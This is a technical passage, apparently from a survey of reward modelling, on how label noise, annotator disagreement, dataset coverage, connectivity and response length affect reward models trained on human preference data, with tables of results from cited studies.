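Chowdhury and colleagues tested smoothing and the correction on a task where the model completes film reviews in a positive tone. They flipped 40% of 10,000 labels, trained reward models and then optimised policies against them. Average reward, measured by a separate sentiment classifier, was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. The flipped dataset was equivalent to only 400 clean comparisons by the noise formula. The policies still did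 well, which suggests the task is much easier than judging open-ended answers.

The correction also requires an estimate of e, which Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing by validation. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses symmetric losses, which don't need this estimate. In a symmetric loss, L and L′ always add up to a constant C, so the average loss under random flips is (1 − 2e)L + eC, and the same scores minimise it whatever the value of e.

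### Errors that follow a pattern

Random flips cancel out because they fall on every kind of pair. Suppose instead that annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time when the shorter one is better. If such pairs make up a tenth of the collection and all other labels are correct, only 6% of labels are wrong. Flipping 6% of labels at random would raise the number of comparisons needed by about 29%. But because these errors are concentrated in one kind of pair, the reward model learns the wrong order for that whole tenth, and collecting more labels in the same way only strengthens the error.

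Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated errors of this kind in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They chose which pairs to flip using a formula based on response length, the policy's probabilities and the gap between the two scores, so similar pairs tended to get the same treatment. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback ranked clean test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Correction for random flips | Loss that models the pattern |
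|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO lost 70% of its advantage over guessing. The damage to the policies was less consistent. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the DPO policy's win rate against its starting model from 67% to 64%, as judged by an AI model. On another dataset, HH_Golden, the win rate fell from 87% to 27%.

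The last column comes from a method that estimates a separate flip rate, e, for each pair. It predicts the recorded label with the same formula used for random flips, (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), but sets e with a logistic regression on features of the pair. In these tests the regression used response length, which also helped determine the flips. But real annotators may share a shortcut that none of the chosen features captures.

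Developers can't tell from labels alone whether annotators wrongly favour long responses or really like them. If the estimated flip rate exceeds 50%, the method trains the model towards the opposite of the recorded label. This is correct only if the labels were wrong, which a developer can check with pairs built to expose the suspected shortcut.

Correcting for the wrong kind of noise can be worse than not correcting at all. With 40% of labels flipped, the correction for random noise did worse than ordinary DPO. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, found something similar when they flipped labels in Anthropic's dialogues to favour shorter responses. Once 20% of labels were flipped, a robust method called Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO.

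Cho and colleagues propose giving less weight to pairs whose preferences are easily weakened, instead of estimating how often labels are wrong. At each step, they make a small trial change to the policy in the direction that most weakens its preferences across the current batch. They then reduce the weight of the pairs whose preferences weaken most. Flipped pairs were more common among these. In their main test, on a larger model, the method beat SimPO, a standard method, by 3.6 points without added flips and by 2.7 points with 20% random flips. It was therefore better overall, but no more resistant to noise in that test.

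### How much a disputed label is worth

Dropping disputed pairs is simpler than changing the loss. By the noise formula, a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² as much as an error-free one. A label that is wrong 40% of the time is therefore worth only 4% as much, so dropping it loses a little information.

Ordinary training, however, gives every label the same weight. When N labels of mixed quality address the same question, together they are worth about N times the square of their average signal. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels, 10% of them wrong, and is deciding whether to add 1,000 noisier ones.

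| Labels used for training | Equivalent number of error-free labels |
|---|---|
| 1,000 with 10% errors | 640 |
| The same, plus 1,000 with 30% errors | 720 |
| The same, plus 1,000 with 40% errors | 500 |
| The same, plus 1,000 with 40% errors, weighted by reliability | 680 |

Adding labels with a 30% error rate helps a little, while adding labels with a 40% error rate does harm unless the developer gives them less weight. This may explain why Stiennon and colleagues got better results by keeping low-confidence labels from annotators they had already screened. Screening had probably excluded the least accurate labels, leaving ones that were accurate enough to help.

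The calculation also assumes that the model learns the same thing from noisy pairs as from clean ones. If disputed pairs are the only ones that show how people trade accuracy against completeness, for example, dropping them leaves the model with no information about that tradeoff. Keeping a thousand of them with 40% label errors would give it as much information about the tradeoff as 40 correctly labeled pairs.

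### Training on agreed and disputed pairs

Gooding and Mansoor tested whether disputed pairs are useful by training reward models on four sets of 2,000 pairs from OpenAI's summarisation data, all labelled by more than one annotator. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels, and one was random. Agreement ranged from a pair where all 22 annotators chose the same summary to one where they split 11 to 11.

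The reward models had 13 billion parameters, and the test set had 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The spread produced the most accurate model and the lowest-agreement set clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. They report rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
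|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The best training set depends on what the developer wants to measure. The spread set did best on coherence and relevance, but its correlation with factual consistency was less than half that of the highest-agreement set. That correlation was also below the 0.59 for ROUGE-2, a simple count of word pairs shared with a reference summary. The random set had the highest average across the four measures (0.63, against 0.57 for both the spread set and the highest-agreement set).

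Gooding and Mansoor then used each reward model to train a small summarisation policy. The spread again did best and the lowest-agreement set did worst, this time measured by word overlap with human-written summaries. Word overlap is a poor guide to which summaries people prefer, so this result adds only a little support.

The experiment can't separate the effect of annotator disagreement from the effect of similar quality. Low-agreement pairs probably contained two summaries of nearly equal quality, so their labels were close to coin flips and there was also less difference to learn from. The random test set also favoured mixed training data because it contained both clear and close pairs. The poor result for the lowest-agreement set is convincing. The advantage of the set spread across agreement levels over the random set is much less convincing, because the two had a similar mix of agreement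 levels and sampling error alone is about 1.3 points with 1,267 test pairs.

Meta ran a similar experiment for AI characters that chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (*CharacterFlywheel*; Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). Three annotators chose the more engaging response in each pair. Meta trained reward models on the unanimous pairs only, on all three labels for every pair, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. One type of model scored each response separately, and the other compared the two responses directly. The test sets used either one random label per pair or only unanimous pairs.

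| Training labels | Separate scores, one-label test | Separate scores, unanimous test | Direct comparison, one-label test | Direct comparison, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

On unanimous test pairs, the three kinds of training data gave results within a point of each other. Dropping disputed pairs therefore neither helped nor hurt much, even though it probably removed at least half the data. (If the models did no worse than guessing on disputed test pairs, no more than about half the test pairs can have been unanimous.)

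Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is subjective and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. The correlations with factual consistency in the summarisation experiment also suggest this. A plausible reason is that a factual error often has one right label, which a careless annotator misses, whereas two annotators can reasonably differ about which reply is more engaging. The Meta researchers themselves were stricter about images, keeping only examples with high annotator agreement on whether a character should send an image and how well the image request fitted the conversation.

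### Filters in recent datasets

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* discards more disputed pairs. Three to five annotators judged most pairs on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. As in the later HelpSteer3 collection, the researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which these differed by more than two points. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average judgement rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

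Weighted kappa was 0.49 for the raw judgements, 0.84 after the first filter and 0.88 after the second. But the second filter removes many pairs for being close. For example, judgements of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the filter drops the pair even though two of the three annotators agree. The researchers don't compare training on the filtered pairs with training on the unfiltered ones, so their strong results don't show that the filters helped.

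Weighting the remaining pairs by how strongly annotators preferred the winner, with the loss multiplied by 1, 2 or 3, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%. On the benchmark's hardest chat comparisons, which test fine distinctions, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 83.5%. Close pairs stayed in the data but had less influence on the model.

Some filters use a model's confidence instead of annotators' votes. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 125-million-parameter model labelled pairs from HH-RLHF to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Training on the 30% of pairs that the small model labelled most confidently gave 70.0% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for all its labels and 65.7% for human labels. A separate "gold" reward model determined accuracy, so these figures only directly measure agreement with that model, not with people.

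A filter can also correct labels instead of discarding them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a procedure that uses two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. People who checked the results agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. With a single existing reward model, they agreed with only 57% or 61% of the reversals, depending on the model. Automatic correction therefore needs accurate reward models, since labels reversed at 57% accuracy are still close to random.

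The strongest recent evidence for dropping hard pairs comes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They trained models on half of a dataset, measured the loss on each pair in the other half, and repeated this with different splits. Pairs with a high loss were hard to predict from the rest of the data. Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, by 9–16% compared with ordinary DPO.

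Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, so the researchers argue that hard pairs are mostly not errors. The test does rule out that most of those labels were wrong, but about half could still have been, since reversing random labels only produces different random labels.

Their experiment with model size is more persuasive. On a smaller, carefully curated dataset, a 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of pairs and a 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. If the hard pairs were pure noise, the larger model should have gained little from them. Shen and colleagues similarly found that selecting pairs whose responses differed more in content often helped a 350-million-parameter model but made little difference for models with at least a billion parameters. A threshold tuned on a small model will therefore probably discard too many pairs for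 a large one.

### When the test set is filtered too

Researchers disagree about filtering partly because they measure success differently. A test set of agreed pairs has reliable labels but few close calls, so it can't show what a model lost by not training on them. A test set with one label per pair includes close calls, but a label error rate of e multiplies every true difference in accuracy between models by 1 − 2e.

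One hypothetical reward model is trained only on pairs that annotators agreed on, and a second is trained on all pairs. The first is right on 90% of clear pairs and 52% of close ones, while the second is right on 88% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones. In this example, half of all pairs are close, and annotators mislabel 5% of clear pairs and 35% of close ones.

| Test set | Trained on agreed pairs | Trained on all pairs |
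|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 90% | 88% |
| All pairs, correct labels | 71% | 74% |
| All pairs, one noisy label each | 68.3% | 68.6% |

The filtered test ranks the wrong model higher, and the noisy test shows almost no difference between the models. Both problems appear in the Meta experiment. The one-label test hid most of the improvement over the baseline, and the unanimous test couldn't show whether disputed training pairs had helped with close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has the same problem as the unanimous test because it tested only on strong preferences.

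Close pairs matter because they are common among a trained policy's responses. Researchers can test how well a reward model handles them by keeping them in the test set and collecting several labels for each. If individual labels on close pairs are right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five labels is right 76% of the time.

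## Coverage of prompts and situations

Kinds of request that are missing from the training pairs are usually missing from the held-out pairs too, so even carefully labeled held-out pairs can't show how a reward model scores those requests.

### The coverage coefficient

Let q(x, y) be how often prompt x occurs with response y when the reward model is in use, and p(x, y) how often it occurs in the data. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

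C = max over all (x, y) of q(x, y) / p(x, y)

If C is 1, prompts and responses are distributed in the data exactly as they are in use. If some response that occurs in use never occurs in the data, C is infinite. Each ratio is the product of one factor for how common the prompt is and another for how common the response is given that prompt.

The coefficient limits how much worse the reward model can do in use than on its data. Write e(x, y) for the error in a score. Then

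average e² in use = Σ q × e² = Σ p × (q/p) × e² ≤ C × (average e² on the data)

The mean squared error can therefore grow by a factor of up to C, and its square root, the typical error, by up to √C. They reach these limits only if all the errors fall on the pairs with the largest ratio.

The bound is worse for preferences because each one involves two responses. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) keep the prompts fixed and let each response be up to C times as common in use as in the data. A pair of such responses can be C² times as common, so the typical error in a score difference can grow by a factor of C. They prove that a policy trained against the reward model falls short of the best possible policy by at most a constant times C × √ε, where ε is the reward model's mean squared error on the data. If the typical error √ε is 0.2 and C is 5, then C × √ε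 is 1, which equals the score gap at which one response is preferred 73% of the time.

Song and colleagues give an example in which C is infinite and the data contain only two of three possible responses. DPO can fit those two almost perfectly and still give some probability to the third, even though it has learned nothing about it.

This way of measuring coverage comes from research on learning from fixed datasets. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied it to human comparisons, assuming that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features. In their main bound, the policy's shortfall is proportional to

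coverage coefficient × √(number of features / number of comparisons)

Offsetting a doubled coefficient requires four times as many comparisons. The coefficient depends on features instead of exact responses. Suppose the two responses differ by one unit in accuracy in every pair, but by one unit in tone in only one pair in a hundred. If the two differences are unrelated, the estimated weight on tone has about ten times the standard error of the weight on accuracy. A policy that mainly changes tone then depends on the less precisely estimated weight.

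The bound holds for a cautious policy, which marks down scores in proportion to their uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which choosing the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average, however many comparisons annotators make. The cautious policy's loss there shrinks as comparisons accumulate. They see the KL penalty used in RLHF as a practical form of this caution, since it keeps the policy close to responses the data cover.

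Taken literally, the largest ratio is far too pessimistic for long text. If each token of a 100-token response is 1.1 times as likely in use as in the data, the whole response is about 14,000 times as likely. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore defines a coefficient that also depends on what the reward model can learn. It is based on the reward function, among all those the model could represent, whose error on the target responses is largest relative to its error on the data. If the data supply the reference responses, this coefficient is never more than the square root of the largest ratio, and it reaches that limit only in the worst case, such as when the model could learn any function. A model that has to score similar responses similarly can have a small coefficient even when none of the responses in use appear in the data.

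### Size, wording and held-out accuracy

Coverage depends on how well a dataset matches its intended use, so neither the dataset's size nor the variety of its wording measures it. Five thousand differently worded requests for a refund email cover only one situation. A narrow dataset may give good coverage for a bank whose customers ask about little besides accounts and cards.

Suppose a kind of prompt, such as questions about medication, makes up 1% of the data and 20% of use, so its ratio of use to data is 20. Getting every pair of this kind wrong lowers the reward model's held-out accuracy by at most one point, but lowers its accuracy in use by up to 20 points. The table shows the results if the reward model is right on 80% of all other pairs.

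| Reward model on medication questions | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| As good as elsewhere | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Guesses | 79.7% | 74.0% |
| Always wrong | 79.2% | 64.0% |

With 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.3 points, so none of these drops would stand out. Only about ten of the pairs would be medication questions, too few to measure accuracy on them separately. A developer who collected 400 test pairs of this kind could measure that accuracy with a standard error of about 2.5 points, then weight it at 20% in the overall result.

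Collecting more data from the same source would help, but slowly. If a collection of 10,000 pairs has 100 medication questions, reaching 1,000 by enlarging the whole collection takes another 90,000 pairs. Collecting only medication questions takes another 900 pairs and also lowers their ratio from 20 to about 2.2. If the source contains no medication questions, collecting more data from it won't add any.

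### Comparisons that link responses

Comparisons may not determine how responses rank, even when every response appears in the data. Suppose annotators compare formal replies to a prompt with each other, and casual replies with each other, but never a formal reply with a casual one. Adding 10 to every formal reply's score changes none of the predictions for these pairs, so the data don't show whether people prefer formal or casual replies. Comparisons between one formal reply and one casual reply would link the two groups, as would a chain of comparisons through other responses.

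Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure how well comparisons link responses and call this connectivity. They consider every pair of reward functions, f and g, that the model could represent:

connectivity = minimum over f and g of (average squared disagreement on compared pairs) / (spread of f − g across the responses in use)

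When connectivity is low, two reward functions, f and g, can agree on nearly all the responses annotators compared and still disagree about responses in use, so training has little basis for choosing between them. The disagreement is between the two functions' score differences, and the spread is the variance of f − g among responses to the same prompt.

When each response has a separate score, connectivity depends only on which pairs annotators compare and how often. The following values are calculated from the definition for four responses that are equally common in use. A and B are formal, and C and D are casual.

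| Comparisons | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| All six pairs, equally often | 2.67 |
| A–B, B–C and C–D, equally often | 0.78 |
| The same three, with B–C only 1% of the time | 0.04 |
| A–B and C–D only | 0 |

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in score differences is at most a constant times a complexity term divided by connectivity. The bound is therefore 67 times larger for the third row than for the first. The complexity term is smaller with more comparisons and larger with a more flexible model. The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the model can represent the true scores.

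A second theorem turns this into a lower bound on accuracy that depends on the quality gap between responses, called the margin. A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error is smaller than the true gap between the two responses. Its accuracy is therefore at least the share of test pairs with a gap of k or more, minus a term proportional to 1 / (k² × connectivity), for whichever k makes this bound highest. Poor connectivity does less harm on pairs with large gaps, because the model can make larger errors and still rank them correctly.

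In a synthetic experiment with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they drew the rejected responses. Connectivity was about 4 when they drew them almost evenly, but fell to 0.03 when most were very bad and to 0.006 when most were very good. Accuracy was poor in both of these skewed cases. However, high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, because the measure describes the hardest function to learn and the true function may be easier. Raising connectivity helped only when the quality gaps were large enough to learn from.

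They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. Each model was a linear layer on top of a fixed Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They tested all the models on UltraFeedback pairs that another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, had relabelled.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity to the test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |
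| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |

SHP, which takes its preferences from votes on Reddit comments, had the smallest margin but gave better accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, whose connectivity was much lower. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to those two datasets' emphasis on safety, while UltraFeedback consists of general instructions. UltraFeedback had lower connectivity than SHP but a larger margin, and gave the best accuracy. Both margin and connectivity therefore seem to matter.

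Four datasets and one test set are weak evidence for this, though. PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite being lower on both measures, although the difference is close to the margin of error. The connectivity values are also hard to interpret. In the version of the measure used here, training and test pairs from the same distribution should give a value of 1, but UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 against its own test set. For a linear model, the measure depends on the single direction in which the training pairs vary least relative to the test pairs. That is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs when the model has thousands of features.

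### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

In an early controlled test, LeVine and colleagues (2023) changed either the prompts or the responses given to a reward model and kept everything else the same. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when they translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones.

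Translation lowered the score by only 2 points, even though a translated prompt may have no match in the training data. The base model had learned several languages before it saw any comparisons, which probably let it apply what it then learned about preferences to other languages. The loss from random words is weaker evidence about new situations, because damaging the preferred response can make it the worse of the two while the label still marks it as better.

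Reward models also transfer less well to more distant subjects. The survey describes a model trained to check the steps of mathematical solutions that also worked in physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. Its developers improved the results by adding synthetic examples from fields such as law, philosophy and biology. A change in difficulty can be less of an obstacle than a change in subject. In another study in the survey, reward models trained on easy mathematics problems still improved answers to harder ones, by 8–10% over taking the most common answer.

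In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others. They mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from labels produced by a smaller one, but for comparison they also trained large models on each dataset's own labels. The table shows how often these comparison models, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, matched the labels in three helpfulness datasets.

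| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH-RLHF (helpful) | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful) | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Each column is best read downwards, since some test sets are harder than others. On every test set, the model trained on the same dataset did best, and models from elsewhere were 8.2 points behind on average. The HelpSteer3 model lost about half of the advantage over guessing that a model trained on HH-RLHF had on HH-RLHF's own pairs. (OpenAI's summarisation reward model also lost accuracy when it moved from Reddit posts to news.)

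Dataset size doesn't explain these results. HH-RLHF's helpfulness data had more than six times as many training pairs as HelpSteer3 but gave lower accuracy on UltraFeedback.

Reward models aren't always less accurate on datasets they weren't trained on. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a model trained on RAIL, a different harmlessness dataset, was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. A model's accuracy can also be higher on a new dataset just because the new pairs are easier. The model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data scored 72.5% on its own test set and 92.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

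The weak-to-strong runs allow a rough comparison between poor coverage and poor labels. Across two model families and 24 moves between datasets, models trained on the original labels were 5.2 points behind models trained on the target dataset. Replacing the original labels with those of a smaller model added only 1.15 points to this gap under ordinary training, even though the small models matched only 69–77% of held-out labels in the helpfulness datasets. Le and colleagues reduced the added 1.15 points to 0.23 with a penalty that kept the large model's internal representations close to their original state, but most of the gap from changing datasets remained.

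It would be wrong to read the 5.2 points as the cost of unfamiliar prompts, because changing the dataset changes several things at once:

| Dataset | Average prompt, in tokens | Average preferred response, in tokens | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 565 | 389 | Several people, graded preferences |
| HH-RLHF (helpful) | 162 | 56 | People, choice between two |
| UltraFeedback | 182 | 275 | GPT-4 ratings on several criteria |

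Some of the lost accuracy may come from disagreement between annotators. If HelpSteer3's annotators valued detail and Anthropic's valued brevity, a reward model that learned the first group's preferences perfectly would still lose accuracy on the second group's labels, and broader prompts would not help. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes. To isolate the effect of prompts, researchers would need the same models to write all the responses and the same annotators to judge them.

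### Building a prompt set

Developers who already have users can take prompts from those users' requests. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on about 33,000 prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 80% came from API customers and the rest from annotators. The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with others and took at most 200 from each customer, so that a few heavy users couldn't dominate. They also assigned all of a customer's prompts to just one of the training, validation and test sets, so the test set better reflects what new customers would ask. Over 96% of the prompts were in English.

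Past traffic reflects who used the earlier model and what it could do. People rarely keep asking for things a model does badly, so this traffic may contain few of the requests a better model will attract. Annotators can write some of these prompts in advance. At OpenAI, annotators wrote some prompts freely and based others on uses customers had described when applying for access.

A random sample of traffic can also miss rare requests. If a kind of request occurs once in 10,000 prompts, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample must have about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of containing at least one. Developers therefore set targets for particular subjects or tasks and collect prompts until they reach them. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, covers general requests, science and engineering, programming, and several languages.

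Combining random sampling with targeted selection limits the damage from badly chosen targets. If half the prompts are a random sample of use, no kind of prompt can be more than about twice as common in use as in the data, whatever the other half contains. If 80% are a random sample, the limit is about 1.25 times. These limits apply only to prompts, and only while future use resembles the sampled traffic.

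Harmful requests should make up a larger share of the prompts than they do of traffic, because the coverage coefficient counts every error equally and some errors do much more harm than others. Anthropic collected prompts for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF by asking crowd workers to provoke harmful responses. But the results on UltraFeedback suggest that such prompts can't replace ordinary ones, since the two safety-focused datasets gave the lowest accuracy on general instructions.

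Translating existing prompts into other languages is cheap, but it doesn't cover the situations of the people who speak them. For example, a question about American taxes is still about American taxes when translated into Malay. Translation would miss prompts like those of Chua and colleagues, which are about contested subjects in Malaysia. Such prompts also need annotators who know both the place and the language, which adds to the cost of each label.

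Developers can also use gaps in existing data to decide what to collect next. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two responses whose difference in features is least covered by past comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues suggest choosing among otherwise suitable datasets by their connectivity to the intended use. They recommend calculating connectivity for a simple linear model first, since a more flexible model that includes the linear one can't have higher connectivity. Neither method can find a kind of request that is missing from the data and that the developer hasn't anticipated.

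A more direct check is to train the reward model without one category, such as programming, and measure how much its accuracy on that category falls. If accuracy hardly falls, the model is applying what it learned from the other categories, and the labels may be more useful in one of those.

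## Coverage of response lengths

Even on familiar prompts, a reward model may have to score responses much longer than any in its training data. Length needs separate treatment because it is very easy for a model to detect and is often a sign of quality, since a fuller answer takes more words. The policy can also easily change an answer's length, whereas making the answer more accurate may require knowledge the policy lacks.

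### Why longer responses score higher

A reward model may score a longer response higher because people want the extra detail, in which case the higher score is correct. Annotators may also favour length for its own sake. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that they unconsciously take a long answer to be a thorough one. Or the labels may be accurate, but the reward model extends a pattern from modest differences in length to much larger ones.

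Padding a response without adding information helps to separate these causes. If annotators prefer the padded version, they are biased towards length. If they don't, but the reward model scores it higher, the bias comes from the reward model. OpenAI's test with shortened summaries suggested that the reward model was the cause, since it favoured length more than people did.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how extrapolation can go wrong. A reward model has learned to add 0.5 to a response's score for each unit of log length. In its training pairs, the longer response was at most twice as long as the shorter one. The last column shows how much the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 would raise the longer response's probability relative to the shorter one's.

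| Length ratio | Bonus for the longer response | Predicted preference at equal quality | Increase in relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 55% | 8 times |
| 2 | 0.35 | 59% | 32 times |
| 5 | 0.80 | 69% | 3,125 times |
| 10 | 1.15 | 76% | 100,000 times |

The training data covers only the first two rows. A bonus that levelled off at a ratio of two, or turned into a penalty, would fit the training pairs equally well. With the learned bonus, a response ten times as long as another can be one point worse and still score higher.

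The gap in the data is smaller if annotators compared responses of many lengths to the same prompt, such as 100 tokens with 200 and 200 with 400. Four such doublings are enough to cover a tenfold difference in length, which is an example of the connectivity discussed earlier. But the errors add up. If they are independent and the same size at each step, the total over four steps has twice the standard error of a single step.

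The logarithmic shape is also an assumption. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for assuming a straight-line relation between length and the resulting bias in the score, and trains a small model to fit a curve instead. This should help within the range of lengths in the data, but the curve is still a guess beyond it.

### How much of the early gains came from length

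*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer outputs. The study trained policies with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to open questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues with synthetic labels. Average output length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

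The researchers sorted the outputs into 20-token bands and calculated how much the reward rose within each band. This within-band gain made up 53% of the total reward gain on Stack, 27% on RLCD and only 2% on WebGPT. The WebGPT figure is fragile because the outputs from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. It was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together.

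They also replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward at a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model on 56% of WebGPT prompts, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The corresponding figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

The judges may have favoured long answers, but that would only partly explain the result. When the researchers took the longest of eight samples from the starting model, the judges preferred it on only 48% of WebGPT prompts, although these answers were longer than those of the policy trained on the formula (141 tokens against 118). Training towards a target length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy lengthened its answers with more descriptive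 text.

The reward models relied on length far more than the labels justified. The longer response won only 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons, yet among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn. The longer response won in most of the pairs that the models predicted most confidently, and it lost in nearly all the pairs they confidently got wrong. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted length against reward for 4,000 outputs, using a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, and found a similarly strong relationship.

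### Newer reward models can penalise length

Several more recent reward models have the opposite problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

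An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several newer models did the reverse and more often ranked the wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was wordy. It may be right to score a padded solution below a concise one, but not below a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues link these errors to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses. That is plausible, though they didn't train the same model with and without the curation.

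The same experiments show why a correlation between length and score is poor evidence of bias. Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, one of the models that penalised wordiness, still tended to score longer responses higher on the RewardBench 2 benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.27), possibly because those responses were better.

Benchmarks can instead collect pairs in which style and quality conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses three such benchmarks. RM-Bench-Hard sets style against quality, JudgeBiasBench has separate subsets for length and six other superficial cues, and Arena-StyleConflict consists of public votes that went against the style cue. A low score on such pairs shows that a reward model follows the cue, but a high score is less informative if the better response is always shorter, because a model that penalises length will also score well. Fein and colleagues' test avoids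 this problem by making the correct answer long in one condition and short in the other.

### Changing the training pairs

Singhal and colleagues tested length balancing, which discards preference pairs until the longer response is preferred in half of them at each size of length difference. They also tried adding random pairings, in which even a rejected answer to the right prompt is labeled as better than a good answer to a different prompt. This trains the reward model to account for whether a response addresses its prompt.

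| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary training: accuracy | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary training: correlation with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Balanced pairs: accuracy | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Balanced pairs: correlation with length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Random pairings added: accuracy | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80.0% |
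| Random pairings added: correlation with length | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Balancing the pairs lowered accuracy on all three datasets, while random pairings lowered the correlation with length without lowering accuracy. On Stack, the policy from balanced pairs beat the ordinary one 57% of the time, with answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257. On RLCD, it won only 44% of the time.

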